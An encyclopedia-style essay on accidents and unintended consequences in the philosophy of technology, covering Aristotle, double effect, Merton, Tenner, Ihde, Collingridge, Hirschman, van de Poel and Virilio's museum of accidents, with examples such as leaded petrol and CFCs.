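# Accidents and Unintended Consequences in the Philosophy of Technology

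## What counts as an accident and what counts as an unintended consequence

Philosophy of technology studies tools, machines and technical systems, how people design them, and how they affect the societies that depend on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, the field emerged gradually over the last century and a half, and for most of that time its writers cared more about technology's impact on society than about technology itself. Accidents concern people interested in either subject. An engineer wants to know which plate gave way in a burst boiler, while a social critic wants to know how thousands of reasonable car purchases produced a traffic jam.

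An accident is a harmful event that the people who built or ran a technology did not intend. An unintended consequence is any effect of an action that was not part of its aim, whether or not anyone foresaw it. This term is wider because it includes slow changes as well as sudden events, and welcome effects as well as harmful ones. Marilyn Averill's encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* mentions studies from 2004 suggesting that pain relievers such as Vioxx and Celebrex may lower the risk of cancer while raising the risk of heart attacks. For a patient who took the pills only to relieve pain, both effects would be unintended.

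### Intended, foreseen and foreseeable effects

To classify an effect, we have to ask whether the people who acted intended it, whether they foresaw it, and, if they didn't foresee it, whether they could have.

People intend an effect when they act to bring it about, either as their goal or as a means to it. A rough test is whether they would think the action had failed if the effect had not occurred. The owner of a dye works who kills fish by discharging waste into a river would not think the discharge had failed if the fish had survived, so the owner did not intend to kill them.

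Foresight is harder to determine, because it comes in degrees and because knowledge in an organisation is spread across many people. A car maker knows that people will die in its cars next year, but not who or where. If an engineer writes a memo about a weak valve and the plant manager never reads it, it is unclear whether "the company" foresaw the leak. Foreseeability, by contrast, concerns what a competent person would have found out with the knowledge of the time and reasonable effort, so it sets a standard for people as well as describing them. Averill includes effects "that should have been anticipated" when she discusses who, if anyone, should be held legally, politically or morally responsible for the result.

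Social scientists have often treated the first two questions as one. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences; later writers mostly preferred "unintended" and treated the words as synonyms. The political scientist Frank de Zwart objected, in *Unintended but Not Unanticipated Consequences* (2015), that this hides a real class of effects that people did not want but did expect. If "unintended" also means "unforeseen", an official who approved a policy knowing its costs appears to have been surprised by them.

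Averill makes this slip when she defines side effects as "additional, unanticipated effects" and gives as her example the stomach irritation that aspirin causes, which doctors have long expected. She later separates unintended from unanticipated consequences, but her wording places effects that people suspected or knew to be likely under "unanticipated", which reverses the terms. One encyclopedia entry cannot establish how a whole discipline writes, but it does show that a writer who has the distinction in mind can still confuse the two. The merged usage also survives because people usually write down their aims but seldom record the harms they expected, so a historian can show that an effect was unintended far more easily than that it was unforeseen. That is a reason to be cautious about particular cases, but not to treat the two words as synonyms.

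Moral philosophers have long relied on the gap that de Zwart wants to restore. The doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the credit for introducing it usually goes to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that he aims at saving his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 has four conditions:

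- the act is good in itself, or at least indifferent
- the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one
- the bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about
- there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The usual illustration of the doctrine of double effect is a pair of bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that nearby civilians will die, perhaps in the same numbers. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the terror bomber but may excuse the tactical bomber.

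Even under the doctrine of double effect, not intending a harm is not a sufficient defence. A doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine may aim only to relieve the pain, but she still acts wrongly, because kidney stones are not grave enough to justify causing a death. Michael Walzer (1977) added that people who cause a foreseen harm must be willing to take on extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm. Critics have also asked how closely a harm can be connected to the means before it stops being a side effect, and there is no agreed answer.

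Joshua Knobe (2003, 2006) found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. If a man diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track worker, many will say that he meant the worker to die. If he does the same thing to save five people, they will see the death as a regrettable side effect. Whether someone intended a result may therefore not be a neutral question that an accident inquiry can settle before it considers blame, and the public may well think that a company it already dislikes meant to cause its disasters.

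### Aristotle on accident and chance

An accident is a mishap in ordinary English, but in philosophy it can also be a feature that a thing merely happens to have. Both senses go back to Aristotle, and writers on technology use both, sometimes in the same sentence.

Aristotle, in *Topics*, defines an accident as something that may either belong or not belong to one and the same thing. A man who is sitting can stand up and remain the same man, and a white thing can stop being white. In this sense, red paint is an accident of a fire engine, which would still be a fire engine if it were painted green.

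In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle also applies the word "accident" to events. A man digs a hole for a plant and finds treasure, though digging does not necessarily or even usually lead to treasure. A traveller lands on the island of Aegina without intending to, because a storm drove him off course or pirates captured him. In the same chapter, Aristotle gives another meaning that discussions of technology tend to overlook. An accident can also be a feature that belongs to a thing because of what it is but is not part of its essence, such as a triangle's having angles equal to two right angles. He says accidents of this sort may be eternal.

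The difference matters when someone calls shipwreck an accident of ships. On the model of the buried treasure, the phrase means that wrecks sometimes happen to ships. On the model of the triangle, it means that being able to sink follows from being a ship, so no shipbuilder can remove it. The French theorist Paul Virilio's idea that every technology brings its own accident depends on something close to the second meaning.

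Elsewhere in the *Metaphysics*, reprinted in *The Complete Aristotle*, Aristotle says that a man who builds a house does not make every attribute that comes into being along with it. The same house may be pleasant for some people and hurtful to others, and neither result is the aim of the art of building. This is an early statement of the designer's position, in which the builder controls only a few of the finished object's indefinitely many features.

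In the *Physics* (English translation hosted by MIT OpenCourseWare), Aristotle confines chance to events that happen neither always nor for the most part, and that look as though they could have served a purpose but did not come about for that purpose. *Tuche*, translated as "chance", applies only to agents who can deliberate and choose. His example is a man collecting subscriptions for a feast, who goes somewhere on other business and happens to get his money there. He would have gone for the money had he known. *Automaton*, or "spontaneity", is the wider term and also covers animals and lifeless objects. A horse wanders off and so escapes harm; a tripod falls and lands on its feet, ready to serve as a seat; a stone drops and hits a man. The stone counts because someone could have thrown it to hit him.

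A mechanic goes back to a boiler room for his coat, and the boiler bursts while he is there. The burst is a matter of *automaton*, since boilers don't make choices. His being in the room is ill fortune of the *tuche* kind, because he chose to go there for another reason. Most industrial accidents involve both a thing that fails and people whose decisions, sensible enough at the time, put them or others in danger.

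Aristotle also answers an objection that still comes up after disasters, that nothing is an accident because everything has a cause. In the version he knew, a man goes to the market and runs into someone he wanted to see, and the objector says this wasn't chance because the man was there to shop. Aristotle agrees that the wish to shop caused the meeting, but he still calls the meeting chance because the wish caused it only incidentally, and many other errands could have led to it too. Similarly, an investigator who traces the burst to the corroded plate has explained it but hasn't shown that it was no accident.

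Aristotle's requirement that chance events be rare is harder to reconcile with modern usage. He says that nobody attributes frequent rain in winter to coincidence, though people do attribute frequent rain in summer to it. By that standard, a harm that occurs every weekday morning cannot be a matter of chance, even if nobody wants it. A definition of accident based on intention can include harms that occur this regularly.

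### Malfunction, side effect and misuse

Intention and foresight are facts about people, but we can also ask what the device was doing when the harm occurred. In a malfunction, the device fails to do what it was designed to do, as when a brake does not hold. In a side effect, the device works as designed but also does something else, as when a diesel engine pulls a lorry and pollutes the air. In misuse, the device may work perfectly, but a person uses it for a harmful or improper end that its designers did not have in mind.

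In 2004 the lawyer and judge Richard Posner, whom Averill cites, sorted man-made catastrophes in much the same way, into accidents with products such as particle accelerators, side effects such as climate change, and deliberate destruction with dangerous inventions. Such categories are not always distinct. Averill notes that an apparent operator error may result from a machine too complicated to operate safely. An unplanned use is also not always a misuse, as when someone opens a paint tin with a screwdriver. The French scholar Michel de Certeau saw people's unofficial uses of products as a way of asserting their independence from the designer.

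Malfunctions and side effects are hardest to tell apart when nobody has fixed exactly what a device is for. *Technological Accidents, Accidental Technologies* (Brouwer and van Tuinen, 2023) raises this problem about artificial intelligence and machine learning. e-flux's announcement of the book raises the question of whether the events that come to mind are accidents at all or "extended forms of functionality", unwanted but not dysfunctional in the way that a derailed train is. A derailment is clearly a malfunction because everyone agrees that a train should stay on the rails. Without such an agreed specification, calling a result a malfunction can mean little more than that we dislike it.

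### Devices and sociotechnical systems

Many harms cannot be traced to one device. A sociotechnical system consists of devices and the people, organisations and rules that make them work. Vermaas, Kroes and colleagues (2011), in *Ethics and Unintended Consequences of Technology*, point out that technical artefacts are often parts of such systems, and that the systems help determine the consequences of using the artefacts. They then ask how far engineers can predict a design's consequences while still working on it.

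An airliner, for example, is a device, but civil aviation also includes pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, airports, airlines, fuel suppliers, training schools, licensing authorities and many rules, including which words to use on the radio. Without the controllers and the rules, nobody could safely fly even a working airliner into a busy airport. Two working aircraft can collide on a foggy runway because a crew and a controller understood a message differently. An inspector who examined only the wreckage would find no defect that explained the crash. The fault lies in the communication between people, and the remedy is likely to be a change in procedure.

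Where we draw a system's boundary affects how we classify an event. If a pilot misreads an instrument, that is a human error when the system is only the instrument, but a system failure when the system also includes the pilot's training and the cockpit layout.

### Four cases

The distinctions give different results for a burst boiler, a drug's known side effect, traffic congestion and a stolen car used in a robbery.

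| Case | Did anyone intend the harm? | Did anyone foresee it? | Could anyone have foreseen it? | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst boiler | No | Seldom that particular burst | Often, by inspection | Malfunction |
| Drug's known side effect | No | Yes | Yes | Side effect of a device |
| Traffic congestion | No | Yes | Yes | Side effect of a system |
| Stolen car in a robbery | Yes, the robber | The car maker foresees theft in general | Yes, in general | Misuse |

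The boiler failure is the only one of the four cases that everybody would readily call an accident, but whether it was foreseeable depends on its cause. If corrosion thinned the plate over several years, an inspector could have measured it. If the metal failed in a way that no engineer of the period understood, no inspection would have helped, and it would be unfair to say the owner should have known.

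The drug's maker prints the harmful effect on the leaflet, and the doctor prescribes the drug anyway because the benefit is larger. This is a plain case of de Zwart's neglected class, and it has the structure of double effect: a good aim, a bad effect that does not serve the aim, and a judgement that the good outweighs the bad. That judgement can be mistaken. The patient can also reasonably complain if nobody passed on the warning, even though the harm was unintended.

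A traffic jam is an unintended consequence. Each driver wants to get to work and none wants the jam, though nearly all expect it. "Accident" fits it badly, because there is no single event to point to and no one driver could have prevented it by staying home. Every car may be working perfectly. Congestion also fails Aristotle's test for chance, which excludes things that usually happen.

Whether a consequence is unintended depends on whose intentions are meant. When a robber uses a stolen car, he intends the robbery, but the car's maker and owner do not, so for them the car's part in it is an unintended consequence of building and parking it. That part is not an accident, because the person operating the technology at the time meant the harm. If he unintentionally knocks down a pedestrian as he drives away, that collision is an accident in the course of a misuse.

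### One technology and the whole system

The boiler and the traffic jam also differ in what we must study to explain them, and philosophers have divided along a similar line. Carl Mitcham called the older tradition "humanities philosophy of technology". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its members tend to treat technology as a black box, a single phenomenon whose relation to politics, morality or freedom they try to understand. Analytic philosophers of technology, active since the 1960s, study artefacts themselves and the practice of engineering.

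An accident of one technology is a harmful event that depends on a particular kind of device, as a boiler explosion depends on boilers. It happens at a particular time and place, and engineers can often make the next one less likely by changing the device or how people run it. Someone who describes a whole technological system as accidental in character is making a different type of claim, that unintended harm is inherent in how many technologies operate together in an arrangement no one designed as a whole. A long list of boiler explosions would not establish this, since each might have its own cause and repair. Establishing it requires showing that the harm would continue even if every device in the system worked as its makers intended.

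## Why designers fail to foresee what their technology will do

After a boiler bursts, an inspector can often show that someone could have foreseen it, but explaining why nobody did is harder. The best-known list of reasons comes from Merton's 1936 article on unanticipated consequences. The article covers all purposeful action, including laws and religious movements, so the technological examples below are not Merton's.

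### Merton's five sources

The simplest reason for this failure is ignorance. The relevant knowledge may not exist, or it may take more time or money to find than anyone can spare. Merton also counted as ignorance cases where too many forces interact for anyone to work out the result, though *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists complexity separately. Around 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley proposed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators because they neither burn nor poison people, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide then in use. Midgley could not have looked up the danger to ozone, because Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not argue until 1974 that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone.

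In a case of error, people have the facts but misjudge them. Merton singled out the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again, without checking whether the circumstances are the same. The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4. On its first flight, in June 1996, Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, and the software produced a number too large for the space allotted to it. The guidance units shut down, and the rocket broke up about forty seconds after launch. Both the number format and the new flight path were on record, so this case differs from one in which engineers hold a well-supported belief that turns out to be false.

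Merton's third source is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the intended result so much that they do not consider any others. When computer memory was expensive, programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. Any of them could easily have worked out what might happen in 2000, but few had a reason to, since most expected their programs to be out of use long before then.

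People may also ignore consequences because their basic values require them to act. Merton took his example from Max Weber, who argued that ascetic Protestants worked hard and spent little out of religious duty, and that the wealth they built up then weakened their asceticism. Medicine has a similar case. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Why Things Bite Back*, many more people now need daily care for severe brain damage because more of them survive their injuries. A surgeon who believes she must save her patient does not first estimate how much long-term care such patients will need, and few people would want her to.

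Finally, a public prediction can change what it predicts. Merton pointed out that forecasting a comet's return does not alter its orbit, whereas Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent it. Similarly, experts warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, companies and governments repaired their programs, and little went wrong. *Unintended Consequences* calls this millennium bug a false alarm. That may be unfair to the people who did the repairs. But organisations that did much less also had little trouble, which suggests that some of the fear was exaggerated. When a harm does not occur after a warning, it is often impossible to tell whether the warning was mistaken or led people to prevent the harm.

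Better forecasting would help with ignorance and error, but less with interests and values, because people driven by these either ignore the forecast or go ahead despite it. Merton's list is famous, but it has also had less scrutiny than one might expect. Mica found that later sociologists accepted, extended or abandoned it with little reference to one another's work.

### Tenner's revenge effects

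Merton's sources apply to a new tax as well as to a new machine. Machines raise a further difficulty, because manufacturers sell thousands of copies to strangers who fit them into their own routines. Edward Tenner, in his book *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), collected cases in which this turned an improvement against its users. He called them revenge effects, "ironic unintended consequences" of human ingenuity, and divided them into five types:

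- Rearranging effects move a problem or change its nature. Air conditioners cool the rooms of a city and heat its streets.
- Repeating effects occur when people use the time a device saves to do the same task more often. The blog Farnam Street gives the example of household appliances, which raised standards of cleanliness, so that people spend as long on housework as before.
- Recomplicating effects make a simple task elaborate again, as when a caller goes round and round a voice mail menu.
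- Regenerating effects bring the original problem back, often in a worse form. A pesticide can kill the pest's natural predators, or leave alive only the insects that resist it.
- Recongesting effects fill up a space that technology has opened, as debris from space exploration has begun to fill the orbits around the Earth.

Unintended effects are hard to foresee partly because a prototype rarely shows them. One air conditioner hardly warms a street, and one spraying of insecticide does not produce a resistant insect population. The effects appear when many people use the technology, or use it for years, and by then the designer has usually moved on to other work.

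Tenner also noticed a shift from acute problems to chronic ones. A doctor or engineer overcomes a sudden, visible danger, and a slower problem takes its place. The London Review of Books mentions traffic congestion and the repetitive strain injuries of people who work at screens, both of which are hard to separate from the system around them.

A reviewer in Invention & Technology complained that Tenner gives too little space to pleasant surprises, which he has to call "reverse revenge" effects. The reviewer argued that we are equally bad at predicting good and bad surprises, so a theory of why things unexpectedly go wrong should also cover why they go right. This is a fair criticism of the book's title. Tenner's five types sort outcomes whose causes have little in common. An air conditioner heats the street because of physics, while appliances fail to save time because people's expectations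 rise. A designer can still use the list as questions to ask about a new product.

### Ihde on what designers can decide

In most of Tenner's cases, people use the device more or less as its makers intended. The American philosopher Don Ihde was more interested in cases where they do not. *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination* (Ihde 2008) defines the designer fallacy as the belief that designers can build a technology's purposes and uses into it. The name echoes the "intentional fallacy", literary critics' term for the mistake of assuming that an author's intention settles what a poem means.

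Ihde's other claim is that technologies are multistable: one artefact can settle into several uses, each of which makes sense within some group's way of life. One of his examples is the bow. English archers shot a long bow standing on the ground, while Mongol archers shot a short one from horseback, and the two practices differ in posture, training and tactics. Physical facts limit the possible uses, so a bow too long to swing across a horse's neck will not become a cavalry weapon.

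The history of the phonograph fits Ihde's view. In 1878 Thomas Edison listed its likely uses and put letter writing and dictation first, ahead of music. He understood the mechanism better than anyone, so a lack of engineering knowledge does not explain this ranking. Music, the use that made the phonograph famous, depended on performers, record shops and listeners' habits, most of which did not yet exist.

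Designers cannot predict every use of their technology, because they would have to think of uses that nobody has thought of yet. The French thinker Jacques Ellul held more broadly that every technique has effects nobody can foresee. But designers still have some influence over use and some duty to think about it. They can watch what early buyers do, and they can consider several likely uses without knowing which will become most common. For example, a company that sells a strong solvent in small, cheap, attractive tins can reasonably expect that some children will sniff it.

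### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why designers often cannot later correct a harm they did not foresee. Croy (1996) sets out the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a harm, someone must know that the technology has or will have the harmful effect, and someone must be able to change the technology. While the technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what is wrong with it, and by the time they know, "control has become costly and slow".

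Collingridge thought technologies become hard to control because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds the political reason that a technology gathers supporters who have an interest in keeping it. Kudina and Verbeek, quoted in *An absurdist ethics of AI*, describe a moral version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology may change the values we would use to judge its effects before we know what those effects are.

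Collingridge thought early prediction impossible but control still possible, so he advised people to make "corrigible" decisions. A decision is corrigible if people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and correct it at little cost. Croy objects that corrigibility itself costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of future mistakes. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have set a budget for monitoring it. Croy also thinks the choice between total ignorance and late knowledge is too stark, because people in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars.

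Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* offers material for a partial answer. We may know something about a class of decisions even when we know little about the technology. For example, a system of many small units leaves more options open than a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. A planner who does not know what will go wrong with a giant power station can therefore still know that it will be hard to abandon. This does not settle how much extra to pay for the smaller units, so it does not fully answer Croy's objection.

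The dilemma is better understood as a common tendency than as a law, because late control sometimes works. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper. The small number of producers and the prospect of substitutes helped them reach agreement.

### The motor car in all four accounts

Collingridge's own example was the motor car, and its history is long enough to compare his account with the other three.

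| Effect of the motor car | Account that fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smog | Merton (ignorance) | Chemists worked out how sunlight turns exhaust into smog only around 1950 |
| Lead poisoning from petrol | Merton (immediate interest) | Producers went ahead despite warnings |
| New roads that fill with traffic | Tenner (recongesting) | Easier driving attracts more drivers |
| Cars as engines for farm work | Ihde | Users found another stable use |
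| Cities that cannot do without cars | Collingridge | Homes, shops and jobs came to depend on driving |

According to Croy, Collingridge included lead in petrol among the problems that people in 1908 could not anticipate. That is true of 1908, because lead was not added to petrol until the 1920s, when Midgley was again the chemist responsible. By then doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. Workers who made the additive died in 1924, and specialists such as Alice Hamilton warned against exposing the public to it. The companies wanted an engine that did not knock, and the additive was a cheap way to get one. Midgley's two best-known inventions therefore fall under different headings in Merton's list, because only the harm from CFCs was beyond the knowledge of the time.

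Collingridge's account explains why leaded petrol stayed in use for so long. Oil refineries and engine makers came to rely on the lead additive, and the United States did not end the sale of leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Traffic that returns after a city widens a road is a revenge effect of the kind Tenner described. Some people who had travelled at other times, by other routes or by train start taking the wider road, until it is slow again. Ignorance may explain why the first planners were surprised, but by the thousandth widening the pattern was familiar, and interest or habit is the more likely explanation.

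In the early decades of the car, some American farmers jacked up a back wheel and ran a belt from it to power a washing machine or a corn sheller. Ihde's account covers this use better than the others do, because nothing went wrong and no one made a forecasting error that mattered.

Entrenchment also affected people's values, as Kudina and Verbeek would expect. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how American motoring groups in the 1920s promoted the word "jaywalker" for people who crossed the street wherever they liked. City dwellers had earlier tended to blame the driver when a car struck a pedestrian, but many of their grandchildren would first ask whether the pedestrian had been on the crossing.

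### Hirschman's objection

The economist Albert Hirschman distrusted the expectation that every improvement will backfire, which such stories can encourage. Hirschman (1982) noted that people began to talk about unintended effects at about the same time as they began to believe that they could perfect society, and that such effects gave opponents of change a ready argument. His lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) examines the claim that a reform will worsen the very thing it is supposed to improve, which he called the perverse effect.

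In a 1991 book, Hirschman added two related arguments. As *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) summarises them, opponents may call a reform futile because it will make no noticeable difference to the problem, or say that it jeopardises something else people value, such as liberty. Both the left and the right use these arguments, though Hirschman thought the right was fonder of them.

Applied to technology, Hirschman's point is that a critic can say "it will backfire" about seat belts, vaccines and washing machines without knowing anything about them. He also noticed that people who predict a perverse effect are inconsistent, because they claim to know that a change will turn out badly, when anyone who takes unintended consequences seriously ought to admit that they do not know how it will turn out.

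However, an argument's popularity does not make it false, as the blog Six Foot Turkey (2013) points out. Some things do backfire. Given Hirschman's objection, a critic should name the mechanism that would cause the harm and show that the harm is large enough to outweigh the benefit. The claim "Pesticides always make things worse" does not include a mechanism. A critic could instead claim that a particular pesticide kills the wasps that eat the caterpillars, which can be checked by counting the wasps, but would still need to show that this harm outweighs the pesticide's benefit.

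In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer take more risks, and that this had offset the lives saved by safety rules for American cars. Because he named a specific mechanism, other researchers could test his claim. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that American seat belt laws reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others. One study of belts does not refute every claim about risk-taking. But even if belted drivers did take slightly more risks, belts would still be worth having as long as they prevented more deaths than they caused. Critics often overlook that a side effect can reduce a benefit without reversing it.

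### New technology as a social experiment

If early prediction is unreliable and late correction is expensive, a society might introduce a technology in small steps and watch what happens. Van de Poel (2015) proposes this answer to Collingridge in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks easily. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a known design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only one respect. Engineers have run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years, but that is very little experience for judging the storage of waste for up to 10,000 years.

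Van de Poel argues that introducing such a technology is already an experiment on society, whether or not anyone admits it. John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), compares the smartphone with a new cancer drug. Regulators would have required years of trials before allowing the drug's sale, yet Apple sold the iPhone without any such trials. Van de Poel wants people to run these experiments deliberately and to meet ethical conditions.

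He considers informed consent, the usual rule in medicine, and finds that it does not transfer well. Often nobody can identify everyone a technology will affect. If each of them had to agree, a single person could block a large public benefit. And where the risks are unknown, the information that people would need before consenting does not exist. He therefore starts from four broader principles of medical ethics (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice) and derives sixteen conditions from them. The experimenters should, among other things:

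- exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests
- monitor the effects, and be able and willing to change or stop the experiment
- scale up gradually and avoid locking society in to the technology
- obtain approval from a democratically legitimate body
- give people a way to withdraw, and protect those who are vulnerable
- make sure that harm is reversible or, if that is impossible, compensate the people harmed.

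Monitoring and gradual scaling address Collingridge's problem directly, since they are meant to reveal harm while the technology is still easy to change. An honest trial of leaded petrol in one city, with regular blood tests over many years, might well have revealed the harm without anyone having to predict the future of the car.

Leaded petrol did undergo something like a trial, which shows how such an experiment can mislead. After the deaths of 1924, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined about 250 men, including drivers and garage workers, over several months. It found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, but warned that wider use might produce different results and asked for further study. Sales went ahead, and the government did not follow up as the committee had asked. By van de Poel's standards this was a poor experiment, because it was short and nobody with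 the power to stop sales kept monitoring the effects.

Even a well-run trial would have other difficulties. A small trial cannot reveal effects that depend on scale, such as traffic jams from cars or ozone depletion from refrigerators. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* raises the problem that when a trial includes laws, operators and institutions, the people running it are part of the experiment and cannot control it from outside as a laboratory scientist can. A ministry that has promised voters a new railway, for example, would find it hard to declare the railway a failure. According to Oxford University Press's *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, no institution has formally tested the proposal.

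Irreversible harm is the hardest case. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article about biofuels, observes that the word "experiment" suggests that people can cancel it or withdraw, but with some technologies they cannot. *Editors’ Overview* (Doorn, Spruit and Robaey, 2016) mentions asbestos and DDT, whose dangers became apparent only after a long time. A builder who inhaled asbestos fibres in his twenties and falls ill in his fifties can no longer withdraw from the experiment, and any money a court awards him will not repair his lungs. Some CFCs remain in the atmosphere for about a century, so their effects continue long after sales stop.

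Van de Poel partly allows for this by requiring laboratory tests first and containment of risks as far as reasonably possible. But if a technology might do serious and irreversible harm, monitoring may detect the harm only after it has happened. People then have to decide whether to begin based on a forecast, which Collingridge thought they could not make.

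## The idea that every technology brings its own accident

Anyone deciding whether to introduce a technology needs some forecast of the harm it might do, and Collingridge doubted that people could make one early enough. Paul Virilio thought people could always safely predict that a technology would bring its own kind of accident. In his example, whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck. A technology's specific accident is the kind that can happen only because that technology exists.

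Virilio (1932–2018) grew up in Nantes under German occupation and Allied bombing, trained in stained glass, and later directed a school of architecture in Paris. Hill notes in *Speed and Pessimism* (2020) that he rejected the label of philosopher and never set out his ideas as a system. Virilio compared his method to a staircase: "I jump a step to another idea without bothering with the development". To test his argument about accidents, readers therefore have to assemble it from several short texts and look for the reasoning he skipped.

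### Virilio's argument

Virilio published two different essays called "The Museum of Accidents". One appeared in a French art magazine in 1986 and in English in 1989. He wrote the other for the catalogue of a Paris exhibition, and its English version dates from 2003. Only the 1989 essay mentions the shipwreck. His point about Aristotle is clearest in *Pure War*, a book of conversations with Sylvère Lotringer that first came out in 1983. Together, these texts give an argument in four steps:

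1. Whoever invents a technology also invents its specific accident. In *The Museum of Accidents* (1989), Virilio pairs the ship with the shipwreck, the locomotive with the derailment, the aeroplane with the air crash, and electricity with electrocution.
2. The accident is therefore part of what the technology is. Anyone who acquires a tool, he writes in the same essay, also acquires a danger.
3. Philosophers should therefore reverse Aristotle's ranking of substance over accident. In *Pure War* (2008 edition), Virilio says that classical Aristotelian philosophy treats substance, the thing itself, as necessary and the accident as contingent, but that now "the accident is becoming necessary and substance relative and contingent".
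4. People who make, study or display technology should therefore examine its accidents as well as its successes. Virilio makes this demand in 1989 and again in *The Museum of Accidents* (2003).

The media theorist Cubitt (2010) quotes a broader version of the idea from 1993, in which producing any substance also produces a "typical accident". He adds Jussi Parikka's comment that, on this view, accidents are an inherent part of an entity.

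Virilio gives more than one account of how substance and accident are related. In 1989 he describes a symmetry that puts them on the same level. In *Pure War* he describes an inversion that puts the accident above substance, but a few sentences later he says that substance is both the object and its accident. The shipwreck example supports the milder versions at most. It is also odd to say that the inversion is happening now, because if inventing the ship was enough to make the wreck necessary, the wreck was already necessary in the Bronze Age.

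The space shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Virilio wrote that, given the ill-assorted technologies NASA had put together, the accident was less that the shuttle exploded than that it lifted off. His remark suggests what a full reversal would involve. It is quite a good joke about NASA's complacency, but taken literally it makes success the exception, and shuttles had already completed 24 missions.

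### Why accidents reveal a technology

Virilio also takes accidents seriously because people learn from them what a technology is. In his foreword to *Unknown Quantity* (2002), he borrows the explanation from the poet Paul Valéry, who thought that people stop noticing whatever works repeatedly and automatically. For example, a woman may use a lift for twenty years without thinking about its brake, cable or maintenance contract until it drops half a floor and stops.

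Valéry also described an accident as the appearance of a quality that another quality had masked. An iron ship floats because of its shape, and while it floats few passengers think about the weight of the iron. If water enters through a hole in the hull, that same weight can sink the ship.

In the 1989 essay, Virilio connects this with the view that scientists learn most by trying to refute their theories. He wanted "proof by failure" alongside the usual display of success. This makes sense for machines. A wreck may reveal a limit that nobody had found in a ship, because each safe crossing shows only that the ship could survive that day's weather. But an accident does not always reveal much about the device, as the runway collision showed.

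Virilio attributes the saying "the accident reveals the substance" to Aristotle without giving a reference. He may have had in mind a passage in *On the Soul*, where Aristotle says that knowing a thing's accidents, meaning its properties rather than its mishaps, helps us greatly to know what it is. *Algorithmic Catastrophe* says Virilio thought that technological catastrophe fully realised Aristotle's conflation of the two senses. That may be so, but a thing's properties can tell us what it is without any disaster, and some disasters may tell us little.

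### The museum of accidents

Virilio wrote the earlier essay for the opening of a large science museum at La Villette in Paris in March 1986. He complained that such museums display the achievements of science and hide its errors. The museum he proposed would show breakdowns, to inform the public and to familiarize engineers and scientists with unusual events so that they would not trust their equipment out of habit.

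Virilio's model was the simulator, whose purpose he described as exposing the accident in order not to be exposed to it. A pilot who has practised an engine failure on the ground is better prepared for one in the air. Virilio wanted moving and computer-generated images of the accident as it unfolded, rather than a hall of burnt wreckage, which he thought would only satisfy morbid curiosity.

Virilio also believed that simulation refuted Aristotle's dictum that there is no science of accidents. But Aristotle meant isolated coincidences, whereas shipwrecks have causes that recur over many voyages, so engineers can study them. People can therefore study technological failures systematically, as Virilio's argument requires, without contradicting Aristotle.

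At the end of the 1989 essay, Virilio says that the museum already exists: it is television. By 2003 he thought television served this purpose badly. He argued that Western broadcasters showed catastrophes so often that viewers could no longer see them clearly, while the Soviet media had hidden accidents altogether until Chernobyl. He regarded both as censorship. He thought a museum would give visitors some distance from the images.

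Paul Virilio came closest to building a museum of accidents with *Unknown Quantity*, an exhibition at the Fondation Cartier in Paris from November 2002 to March 2003. It included a large installation by the architect Lebbeus Woods, a sculpture by Nancy Rubins, artists' films and archive television footage. Joseph Nechvatal, an artist who lived near the World Trade Center, reviewed it angrily, objecting that footage of the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not belong in a museum of accidents because the attacks were not an accident.

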